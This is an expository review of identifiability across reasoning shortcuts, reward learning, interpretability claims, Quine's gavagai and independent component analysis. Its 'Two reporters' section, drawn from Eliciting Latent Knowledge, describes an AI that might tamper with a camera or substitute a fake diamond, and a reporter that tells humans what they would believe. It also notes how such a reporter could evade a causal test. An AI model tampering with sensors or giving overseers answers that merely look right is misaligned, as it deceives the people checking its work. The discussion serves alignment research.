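# Identifiability of learned meanings in value learning, concept learning and interpretability

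## What identifiability is

Identifiability is a concept from statistics and econometrics. A quantity is identifiable if every candidate explanation that fits unlimited evidence of a given kind gives it the same value. In machine learning, the question of identifiability comes up when a system learns from outcomes alone, such as labels, choices or predictions, and people then attach meanings to its intermediate variables.

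*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model receives pairs of images of handwritten digits, each pair labelled only with the sum of its digits. The training set holds just two pairs: a 4 with a 5, labelled 9, and a 3 with a 2, labelled 5. A concept extractor maps each image separately to a digit, and an inference layer, fixed in advance, adds the two digits. The intended extractor reads every image correctly. But an extractor that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets all four digits wrong and still fits the labels, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Marconato and colleagues call such a solution a reasoning shortcut.

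Each of the four images could show any of ten digits, so there are 10,000 possible readings. Ten ordered pairs of digits sum to 9 and six sum to 5, so 60 readings fit both labels. The correct reading fits the two labels no better than the other 59 do.

### A hidden object and its evidence

Econometrics, causal inference and several other fields each developed their own definition of identifiability. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) puts these definitions into one scheme. The scheme consists of a set M of candidate objects, a map E from each object to the evidence it would produce, and a map P from each object to the value one wants to learn. In the digit example, M is the set of 10,000 readings, E(m) is the pair of sums that a reading m produces, and P(m) could be the digit that m assigns to the image of the 4.

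The equivalence class of an object m consists of every m′ in M with E(m′) = E(m). More evidence of the same kind cannot separate the members of a class. Across the class of 60 readings, the image of the 4 can be read as any of the ten digits, and the image of the 2 as any digit from 0 to 5. Basse and Bojinov call such a set of possible values the identification region. A quantity is identifiable when its region contains a single value. The two labels do make some quantities identifiable. The digits for the 4 and the 5 must sum to 9, so exactly one of them is odd.

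In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a slightly stricter definition, which requires the quantity to be constant within each class and to vary from one class to another. The second condition excludes properties that all the classes share. For example, all 10,000 readings assign whole numbers, so that property can't help identify the true class.

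What counts as a class depends on the kind of evidence. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up doesn't reveal the difference, but a magnet does. In the digit example, further labelled pairs reveal the difference, as the magnet does for the filings.

| Labelled pairs | Readings that fit | Possible digits for the image of the 4 |
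|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 to 9 |
| 4 and 5 make 9 | 1,000 | 0 to 9 |
| Also 3 and 2 make 5 | 60 | 0 to 9 |
| Also 4 and 2 make 6 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Also 4 and 4 make 8 | 1 | 4 |

After the third label, any one of the four digits determines the other three. If the 4 is assigned t, the 5 must be assigned 9 − t, the 2 must be assigned 6 − t and the 3 must be assigned t − 1. Labelling a pair of equal digits with its sum determines t. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) applies the same step to MNIST-Addition, the full benchmark with all 100 combinations of digits. Write α(c) for the digit that the extractor assigns to an image of c. The pair (c, c) gives α(c) + α(c) = 2c, so α(c) = c for every digit.

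*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) accordingly describes the full benchmark as provably free of shortcuts. This holds only if the extractor processes the two images separately. An extractor that takes both images at once could turn (4, 4) into (3, 5) and still produce the label 8. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* counts a very large number of such solutions on the same data. Identifiability therefore depends on both the evidence and the set of candidates, and a claim about it is incomplete unless it specifies both.

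In this scheme, an assumption removes candidates from M. For example, assuming that the extractor never assigns the same digit to images of different digits leaves 36 of the 60 readings, including the wrong reading above. Basse and Bojinov distinguish assumptions that evidence could contradict from those it could not. A label of 0 for a pair of images showing 4 and 5 would contradict the assumption about the extractor, because only two zeros sum to 0, so the extractor would have to read both images as 0.

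Their running example, missing responses, shows why the distinction is useful. Suppose 80 per cent of a population responds, every response lies between 0 and 1, and the observed average is 0.6. The average for the whole population then lies between 0.48, if every missing response is 0, and 0.68, if every missing response is 1. Assuming that the missing responses have the same distribution as the observed ones gives exactly 0.6, but the observed responses cannot be used to test that assumption, because it is about the missing ones. The range is less precise, but it requires only that the missing responses also lie between 0 and 1.

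### The constancy criterion

Most of the systems in question are neural networks, which are functions made of successive layers of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that an intermediate layer computes from it. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it.

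In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) treats a network of this kind as a predictor f = c ∘ h, where h maps an input to its representation and the head c maps the representation to the output. The hidden object is the pair (h, c), and the evidence is f. Two predictors count as the same if they differ only on a set of inputs with total probability zero. Let P be some property of the representation, such as whether it contains information about the background of an image.

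The criterion is that P is identifiable from the predictor exactly when P is constant on every equivalence class of pairs with the same predictor. This is also exactly the condition under which some rule Q computes the property from the predictor alone, so that P(h, c) = Q(c ∘ h). The first equivalence only restates the definition. The second takes two steps:

- Suppose P is constant on every class. For a given predictor f, pick any pair that produces it and let Q(f) be the value of P for that pair. A different pick would give the same value, since all such pairs lie in one class, so Q is well defined.
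- Suppose a rule Q exists. If two pairs produce the same predictor f, then P equals Q(f) for both of them, so P is constant on the class.

The argument does not require the object to be a neural network. Sevetlidis presents the theorem as an instance of a general principle of identification. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) gives the statistical version, in which a function of a model's parameters is identified if it has the same value for any two parameter settings that imply the same distribution of data.

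For example, the softmax, the last step in many classifiers, turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The scores 2, 1, 0 and the scores 5, 4, 3 both give the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities therefore identify only the differences between the scores, and the scores are said to be identifiable up to a common added constant.

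Two members of a class that differ on a property are enough to prove that the property is not identifiable. Sevetlidis constructs such pairs for many properties at once. The construction appends an extra quantity q(x) to any representation h(x), giving (h(x), q(x)), and uses a new head that ignores q(x). The new predictor gives the same output on every input, so its loss is also the same. For example, if an image's label depends only on the object in it, one representation can keep only the object while another also keeps the background, and both lead to the same predictions. Correct predictions therefore cannot show that a representation is compressed or that it has discarded irrelevant information.

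The construction works only if M contains the enlarged pairs, and a network with a fixed, narrow intermediate layer may have no room for them. Other restrictions can also help. If the head is injective, meaning that it sends different representations to different outputs, then mirroring the input image leaves the representation unchanged exactly when it leaves the output unchanged, so we can test for this invariance using only the predictor. This is the same theorem applied to a smaller M. In practice, people then disagree about whether the restriction holds for the network at hand, which they cannot determine from its predictions alone.

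### Evidence and uses

The pair (h, c) determines the predictor, and the predictor determines its expected loss. Each step discards information, so a property that cannot be identified from the predictor cannot be identified from the loss either. The same comparison can be used to rank any two kinds of evidence and to match evidence to a given purpose.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set up this ordering for reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to each step that an agent can take in some environment, and the agent's task is to maximise the total over time. Researchers often try to infer the reward from an expert's behaviour or from comparisons between courses of action. Let f(R) be the evidence that a source yields about the reward function R in the limit of unlimited data,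 and let g(R) be the answer that some use requires. (The letter f now stands for a source of evidence and no longer for a predictor.) The evidence f suffices for the use g when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all reward functions R₁ and R₂.

Skalse and colleagues then write f ⪯ g and say f is no more ambiguous than g. This condition is the constancy criterion with g as the property.

Suppose the evidence is a complete ranking of three prizes, with A first, B second and C last. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit the ranking, and so do rewards of 3, 2 and 0. The ranking is enough to pick the best prize, because every set of rewards that fits it puts A first. But no number of such rankings would determine the choice between B for certain and a fair coin toss between A and C. The toss is worth 1.5 on average, which is more than B is worth under the first set of rewards and less than B is worth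 under the second.

This is why full identification is often unnecessary. Each use has a tolerance, the amount of ambiguity that leaves its answer unchanged. Someone who wants an optimal policy, a rule of action that earns the most reward, needs only a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Similarly, Marconato and colleagues say that reasoning shortcuts are not an issue when the only goal is accurate labels that comply with the given rules. The digit extractor shows how narrow the tolerance can be. Its wrong reading is harmless for the two pairs in the training set, but given a 4 and a 2, it produces 3 + 4 = 7.

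Two sources of evidence cannot always be ranked by ambiguity. The label for 4 and 5 leaves 1,000 readings and the label for 3 and 2 leaves 600, but neither label determines the sum given by the other. Pooling them leaves the 60 readings that fit both. Each source divides the candidates into classes, and these divisions form a lattice, a structure in which any two members have a coarsest common refinement. The lattice runs from evidence that reveals the object completely to evidence that reveals nothing. Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from f is at least as ambiguous as f. So if an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for some use, anything computed from it alone will be too.

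Much work on reward learning responds to this kind of ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward function remains. Skalse and colleagues instead describe the ambiguity under the assumptions a practitioner already accepts, then ask whether the intended use tolerates it. Their approach seems the safer default, since it does not require anyone to believe an assumption merely because it yields a unique answer.

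### Data, optimisation and generalisation

Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix a lack of identifiability. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term in 1949, described identification as concerning "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject" (quoted by Basse and Bojinov). A million more images of 4 and 5 labelled 9 would help an extractor recognise unusual handwriting, but the same 60 readings would remain. In some tasks, shortcuts survive even when the data contain no errors and cover every combination of concepts, according to Marconato and colleagues.

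Better optimisation does not help either, because all 60 readings already have zero loss. Conversely, a training run may get an identifiable quantity wrong because it stops short of the minimum. Theorems about identifiability usually describe the solutions that minimise the loss, and do not guarantee that any run will find one. A training procedure may also favour some minimisers over others. This tendency, called an inductive bias, can lead to the intended solution in practice without making that solution identifiable from the loss.

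A model generalises well in the statistical sense if it performs as well on new data from the training distribution as it did in training. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry et al., 2024) showed by experiment that this does not fully determine a model's behaviour. The paper trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in both training and testing, and the test loss does not depend on how a model continues it.

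The researchers then measured how often the model's continuations of such prompts still made the counts match. The rate was 43.7 per cent for prompts of length eight, averaged over 20 training runs. They trained two more models with an extra loss term, one on data that encouraged the matching rule and one on data that undermined it. All three reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of rule-following differed widely. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7 per cent to inductive bias, which is reasonable because the loss did not favour any of these behaviours. The hidden object here is the model's behaviour on impossible prompts, so the ambiguity could be found without looking inside the network. Internal variables add further ambiguity, since two networks can agree on every prompt and still compute their answers differently.

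### Agreement between runs and agreement with a true factor

Researchers sometimes train the same network twice, find similar representations and conclude that the network has discovered something real. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero et al., 2026) separates two properties that this inference combines. Let H be a group of transformations we are willing to ignore, such as rotations or reorderings of the coordinates.

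- **Statistical identifiability** up to H holds when the representations r and r′ of any two loss-minimising solutions satisfy r = k ∘ r′ for some k in H. Successful runs agree with one another.
- **Structural identifiability** up to H holds when the representation r of every loss-minimising solution satisfies k ∘ r = u for some k in H, where u is a latent factor, an unobserved variable that generated the data. Successful runs agree with the truth.

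Both definitions in the paper also allow a small error. When that error is zero, structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If k ∘ r = u and k′ ∘ r′ = u, then r = k⁻¹ ∘ k′ ∘ r′, and k⁻¹ ∘ k′ belongs to H because H is a group.

The converse fails, as Nelson and colleagues show with ordinary linear regression. Suppose the true relation is y = x², with x equal to 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and an analyst fits a straight line by least squares. Every run returns the same line, with slope 2 and intercept −1/3. This line is statistically identifiable, but it is not the relation that produced the data. It is the straight line closest to that relation, which may or may not be what the analyst wanted.

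One can produce the same situation with the digits. Add to the loss a penalty on the values assigned to the 4 and the 2, small enough that it never outweighs the loss from a wrong sum. The single best solution then maps 4 to 0, 5 to 9, 2 to 0 and 3 to 5, and every successful run reaches it. Renaming the digits would not correct this mapping, because it assigns the same value to the 4 and the 2.

Nelson and colleagues also measured agreement between separately trained networks, expressing the average distance between two representations as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the distance was 0.219 when they allowed only a reordering of coordinates and 0.131 when they allowed the best linear map. For two runs of ResNet-18, an image classifier, the figures were 0.382 and 0.175. The measured agreement therefore depends heavily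 on which differences are ignored. These measurements concern only statistical identifiability, because they do not compare the representations with any true factors. The networks also only approximately minimise their loss, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with nearly identical output probabilities but very different representations.

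## What it is for an internal variable to have a meaning

Structural identifiability compares a representation with the factors that generated the data, but for most trained networks nobody has a list of those factors. Researchers instead find a variable inside a network and say that it represents smiling, refusal, or the background of a photograph. They could be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

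A network that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds might have an internal variable that is usually high when the background is water.

- Decodability is the claim that the variable carries information about the background. To test it, a researcher labels the backgrounds of some photographs and trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the variable alone. The probe should then do well on new photographs.
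- Causal role is the claim that the network uses the variable as an indicator of the background. The test is to change the variable while leaving the photograph alone. The output should then change as it would if the background had changed.
- Reference is the claim that the variable follows the background from one situation to another. If most of the water in the data is blue, the variable may be following blueness. Photographs of grey lakes and blue walls would tell the two apart.
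- Naming is the claim that "water background" is the right human name, and not "outdoors" or "wet ground". This requires a comparison with rival names on examples where they disagree, and some agreement with how people use the words. A puddle might raise the variable without counting as a water background.

A variable that follows the background everywhere also carries information about it. Most other inferences between the four claims are invalid. In particular, decodability does not imply a causal role, even when the predictions are held exactly fixed.

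### Information that the output ignores

The proof is a construction by Sevetlidis that adds a quantity q(x) to a representation. The head doesn't use q(x), so every prediction stays the same, but a probe can now read q(x) directly. If mirroring the image changes q, the new representation is not invariant to mirroring, even if the old one was. An intervention shows that the network doesn't use q, because replacing q(x) with any other value never changes the output.

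Sevetlidis carried this out on CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with attributes. A network trained to detect smiling reached 93.0 per cent accuracy, using a representation of 512 numbers. For each of 39 other attributes, Sevetlidis appended the attribute's label as a 513th number and trained linear probes for the attribute before and after. The average AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, rose from 0.863 to 1.000. Before the label was appended, the AUC was 0.680 for big lips and 0.977 for baldness. Appending a random number or a shuffled label instead changed the average by less than 0.0001. The smile predictions did not change.

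Sevetlidis changed other properties just as freely. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images of objects and animals, a probe was used to identify which alteration, such as a rotation or a crop, had been applied to an image. Appending features trained to encode the alteration raised the probe's accuracy from 59.5 to 79.1 per cent. On OfficeHome, which has pictures of objects in four styles, appending the style label raised a style probe's accuracy from 66.7 to 100 per cent. Appending random numbers to the CIFAR-10 representation raised its effective rank from 15.9 to 38.7. Effective rank, a rough measure of compression, estimates how many directions the representation's variation is spread over.

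The perfect scores are expected, because the attribute labels were put into the representation by hand. Those labels also came from human annotations, so the example assumes a model that can take them as an extra input. The scores before the change are more informative about ordinary networks. The smile detector was not trained to detect eyeglasses, but a probe found them with an AUC of 0.973. This may be partly because the detector's starting weights came from a network trained on general photographs. The score does not show whether the detector uses eyeglasses to judge smiles.

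A second experiment used networks trained in the usual way on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on water or land backgrounds, labelled by type of bird. Sevetlidis trained networks by five methods, with ten runs each, and selected versions whose validation accuracy and loss were close to those of ordinary training. Two of the methods, called bottlenecks, restrict how much information the representation holds. Another penalises changes in the representation when the image is altered, and the contrastive method moves the representations of birds of the same type closer together. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the combination of bird type and background for which that accuracy is lowest.

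| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Background probe (%) | Effective rank | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 | 88.7 | 35.7 | 59.0 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3 | 82.1 | 1.9 | 55.2 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8 | 85.5 | 1.8 | 54.5 |
| Invariance penalty | 89.0 | 89.3 | 20.8 | 63.1 |
| Contrastive | 88.8 | 89.3 | 18.7 | 60.0 |

Networks with nearly the same test accuracy had very different representations. The bottlenecks made the background harder to decode. If the networks had also stopped relying on the background, worst-group accuracy should have improved, but it did not. Worst-group accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8 to 12 points, so the differences in it may be noise. The networks also perform similarly but do not compute the same function, so this experiment illustrates the point but does not isolate it as the construction does.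 Another method, designed to remove the background from the representation, cut the effective rank by 32.3 but lowered the probe's score by only 0.37 points.

A low probe score also does not prove that the information is missing. Suppose two internal numbers are each 0 or 1, and the background is water exactly when they differ. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, though a later layer could easily compute whether the numbers differ.

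Language models show similar gaps. Joshi and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang (2019), whose probes reached high accuracy even on randomly assigned labels, which suggests that a probe can memorise labels. They also cite Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed information from a model's representations and found no correlation between how easily a probe extracts a property and how much the model's performance depends on it.

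### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues classify claims about networks using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests. Let h be the activations at some layer, and let y = 1 mean that the model refuses.

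An associational question is whether h predicts refusal, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, refusal can be decoded from the layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it, since something in an earlier layer could affect both h and y.

An interventional question is about what happens when a researcher sets h to a chosen value h̃ and lets the rest of the network run. The probability of refusal is then p(y | do(h := h̃)). If this probability differs from the baseline, intervening at this layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. Other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal).

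A counterfactual question concerns one particular event. For example, if the model complied with a harmful prompt x₀ with activations h₀, we can ask what change to h₀ would have made it refuse x₀.

A toy network shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the network refuses a prompt when at least one of two units, a and b, equals 1. Suppose also that both units equal 1 on every harmful prompt and 0 on every harmless one, so a predicts refusal perfectly. Setting a to 1 on a harmless prompt causes a refusal, so a also has a causal effect. But if a is set to 0 on a harmful prompt, the network still refuses, because b equals 1. It would therefore be wrong to say that the network refused this prompt only because of a.

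Counterfactual claims about a network's activations seem easier to establish than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They regard counterfactual claims as exceptionally hard to establish because one must specify everything else that stays fixed. But researchers can observe a network exactly, alter it at any point and reproduce any experiment, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else that feeds into the computation, including any random seed, held fixed. Counterfactuals about concepts are still difficult. For example, the question "Would the model have refused if it had classed the request as harmful?" leaves open which activations to change and what to change them to.

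Similarly, a variable can affect a model's behaviour without doing so as a representation of X. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that makes refusals more likely when they add it, but the direction may mix several concepts, such as harmfulness and an unfriendly tone. To show that the model uses the direction as an indicator of harm, they would also need to check that adding it has the same effect on other kinds of prompts and doesn't change unrelated behaviour.

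In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5 per cent could be read as stronger than the method supported. The figure is rough, partly because language models did the annotation, and seven of them agreed only moderately on the size of the gap (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The scheme also counted verbs such as "encodes" as counterfactual claims, though many authors use the word to mean only that a probe can decode something. Treating the most conventional phrases as harmless lowered the figure to 47 per cent.

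More interventions do not settle what a variable refers to or what to call it if the examples never separate the candidate meanings. Suppose a variable is high on a set of honest texts and low on a set of dishonest ones, but every honest text is formal and every dishonest one is informal. "Honesty" and "formality" then fit the variable equally well. Adding honest informal texts and dishonest formal ones would separate them. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a label belongs to a variable together with the set of examples used for contrast, and that what is identifiable depends on how a researcher can interact with the system. Some candidate meanings might remain inseparable under every interaction.

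### Gavagai

The best-known case comes from *Word and Object*, by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1960). A linguist is trying to translate a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist works out which words express assent and dissent, then asks "Gavagai?" on many occasions. The speaker assents when a rabbit is in view and dissents otherwise.

This is enough to translate the one-word sentence "Gavagai" as "There's a rabbit", but not to determine what the term "gavagai" refers to. It could refer to rabbits, to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, to parts still attached to a rabbit, to the single scattered object made up of all rabbits, or to the property of being a rabbit. A speaker would assent in the same situations under all five readings. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at an attached part and at a stage.

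Questions about identity alone do not settle whether "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits or to their attached parts, because the linguist must already have translated the word for "same". Suppose the linguist touches the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes seems to favour whole rabbits, since an ear is not a foot. But if the word translated as "same" means "belongs to the same rabbit as", the speaker will say yes even if "gavagai" refers to attached parts. Quine argues that the linguist has to translate terms together with the devices for identity, plurals and articles, so an unusual reading of one can compensate for an unusual reading of another. The pair (h, c) has the same freedom, since a change in the head can compensate for a change in the representation.

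The four claims differ in this case too. The speaker's assent carries as much information about attached rabbit parts as about rabbits. Its effects don't distinguish the two either, because a hunter who hears the word and throws a net catches both. The linguist also can't test the speaker with a rabbit that has no parts, because there are none. Since the evidence can't settle the translation, the linguist settles it by assumption. Quine says that a linguist who writes "rabbit" takes for granted that the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages.

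According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine held that there is no fact about what the term refers to, which is a stronger claim than that the linguist cannot know. The argument relies on the premise that only observable behaviour bears on meaning. Someone who rejects the premise can accept that behaviour leaves reference open and still look for other facts that might settle it. In a neural network, researchers can look for such facts in the internal activations. One network might keep a count of whole animals while another keeps a list of body parts, and the two might give the same answers. Inspecting and altering their activations could reveal the different mechanisms, although calling an internal quantity a "count of animals" is itself an interpretation that needs support.

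### Two reporters

Sometimes a situation exists that would separate two meanings, but nobody can label it reliably. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera will record next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans would look good because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake.

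The designers add a second head, the reporter, to find out what is really happening. It reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. Two very different reporters give the right answers in all of these cases.

The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

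| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place and visible on camera | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone and pedestal visibly empty | No | No |
| Diamond gone and a convincing fake on camera | No | Yes |

Training covers only the first two rows, so the two reporters have the same loss. If the labelers ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake. Both reporters' answers carry information about the diamond, and as far as the training data can show, both could correctly be called "diamond in the room". But they refer to different things, since one tracks the diamond itself and the other tracks how it appears to a person.

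Collecting harder cases is an obvious remedy, but it would rule out only some of the faulty reporters. A trusted person could tamper with the vault in a way that fools observers, then label the result truthfully. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws, and the trusted person uses one of them. An observer who considers only three others will miss it, so a reporter that imitates the observer will get the label wrong. A reporter that checks all 100 flaws, while still reasoning only with human concepts, will get the label right, but it would fail later on an attack that exploits some fact about transistors unknown to any human. Christiano and colleagues also consider AI assistants that extend human understanding, and reply that the predictor might still learn things that the assistants could not explain with reasonable resources.

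One could also test causal role. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions from the predictor's state, so its answers would not change if the rest of the state did. This suggests rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the rest of the state. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that could pass this test by using the state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers would depend on the state, but not on what the state implies about the diamond.

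These worst-case arguments show that a bad reporter could pass each kind of training. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would find a good reporter or a bad one. They are right that this is reason enough to worry, since performance in training would look equally good either way.

### Practical success

A natural reply is that an interpretation only needs to work. According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine granted that a practical linguist will equate "gavagai" with "rabbit" and denied only that the choice has an objective basis. In interpretability, Joshi and colleagues attribute a pragmatic position to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who would judge research by its results on proxy tasks, chosen so that success on them would bring an ultimate goal closer. Interpretability has had some practical successes. Concepts extracted from a chess program have improved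 the play of grandmasters, and researchers can induce refusals by adding a direction to a model's activations.

Joshi and colleagues object that such successes often don't generalize. Edits to a model's knowledge can revert when someone paraphrases the question, and probes can fail on data unlike their training data. They argue that success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would produce success on the proxy but not on the real goal.

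The objection is sound, but it requires only that every candidate that passes the proxy test would also serve the intended use, which is a weaker condition than full identifiability. Rabbits and attached rabbit parts meet this condition for anyone who just wants to know when a rabbit is near, so the linguist can safely write "rabbit". The two reporters don't meet it, because they are equally useful only until a convincing fake appears, and the reporter was meant to detect fakes.

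Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for more than practical success. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations. For example, one can double the sum of 3 and 4 by adding first, which gives 7 and then 14, or by doubling first, which gives 6 and 8 and then 14. Either account predicts the output, which is enough for someone who only wants the output. But adding 1 to the first intermediate value changes the output to 16 if the network adds first and 15 if it doubles first, so anyone who plans to intervene needs the account that matches the network. Matching the intermediate values still does not determine what those values should be called. A perfect copy of the human simulator would match every one of them without showing whether "diamond in the room"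 is the right label.

The pragmatist can fairly reply that identifiability theorems rest on assumptions that may fail in deployment. A probe that has passed tests on many unfamiliar kinds of data may deserve more trust than one backed by a theorem whose assumptions nobody has checked. But such tests help only with situations that someone can construct and label, which excludes the convincing fake.

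## Latent factors recovered from observations

The oldest identifiability theorems about latent factors come from statistics and signal processing. Suppose four microphones in a room each record a different mixture of four voices, and an engineer wants to recover the separate voices. In symbols, x = g(z), where x is the list of values recorded at one moment, z is the list of latent factors (the voices, also called sources), and g is the mixing function. The engineer knows x but not z or g. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the factors are statistically independent and looks for an unmixing of x that gives independent outputs.

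A candidate is a mixing function together with a distribution for the factors, and the evidence is the distribution of x. If the mixing function g is linear, then x = Az for an invertible matrix A, and some ambiguities are unavoidable, as Forré (2026) explains in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. The numbering of the voices is arbitrary. Doubling a voice and halving the matching column of A leaves x unchanged, and so does adding a constant to a voice and subtracting its effect from the recordings.

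### The rotation example

For Gaussian factors, a great deal remains. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The rotated pair therefore has the same distribution as the original. If R is the rotation, then x = Az = (AR⁻¹)(Rz), so the matrix AR⁻¹ with the factors Rz explains the recordings as well as A with z does. But the recovered values differ. When z is (1, 1), for example, Rz is (0, 1.41).

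The same argument works for any angle. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that this is the old "factor rotation" problem of factor analysis and give a counting argument for it. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution. Two recordings have two variances and one covariance, and these three numbers cannot determine the four entries of A.

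If a fair coin worth +1 or −1 replaces each Gaussian, the mean is still 0 and the variance is still 1. After the same rotation, the two variables are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. If the coins agree, z₁′ is 0 and z₂′ is 1.41 or −1.41. If they disagree, z₂′ is 0 and z₁′ is 1.41 or −1.41. An analyst who requires independent outputs can therefore reject this rotation. A 90-degree rotation keeps the outputs independent, but it only swaps the coins and flips a sign.

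Darmois and Skitovich proved the general result in the 1950s, and Comon brought it into independent component analysis (ICA) in 1994. If the mixing matrix A is invertible and the sources are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian, the sources are identifiable up to order, scale and shift. If two or more are Gaussian, those sources are identifiable only up to mixing among themselves, as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes. A single Gaussian source avoids this problem because there is no other Gaussian source to mix it with.

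The theorem also suggests finding the sources by searching for the directions that look least Gaussian, since a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than its parts are. A common measure is excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of its fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, −2 for a single coin and −1 for either rotated variable. But Forré points out that the theorem requires only that the sources be non-Gaussian, and a non-Gaussian source can have an excess kurtosis of 0. A search based on kurtosis could fail to find such a source even though it is identifiable.

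Noisy observations require a stronger assumption than non-Gaussianity. A source made of a coin flip plus Gaussian noise is non-Gaussian, but it may be impossible to tell from the data whether that noise belongs to the source or to the microphones. Forré calls a source Gaussian-free if no independent Gaussian part can be split off. Such sources remain identifiable under added Gaussian noise of any covariance if the columns of A are linearly independent.

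### Nonlinear mixing

These results fail once g can be any smooth invertible function. The standard counterexample is the Darmois construction, which *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) defines for any number of variables. For two, it computes

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ given X₁ = x₁).

The second output, y₂, is the percentile of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁. For every value of x₁, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so y₂ is independent of y₁ whatever the data.

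Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the observations are x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂. When the total s = x₁ is at most 1, the construction gives y₁ = s²/2 and y₂ = z₂/s, so the factors (0.2, 0.6) become (0.32, 0.75). The first output is a rescaled total, and the second is z₂'s share of the total. The outputs are independent, but neither is one of the original factors. If the analyst starts with x₂ instead, the construction returns z₂ and z₁ exactly. Both orders give independent outputs, though, so independence is no reason to prefer the second.

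The mixing in this example is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, so linear ICA would have recovered them from the same data. The sources become unidentifiable only because the candidates now include nonlinear functions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out an absurd consequence: any observed variable could count as one of the sources if independence were the only criterion. The construction produces independent outputs even when the true sources depend on each other.

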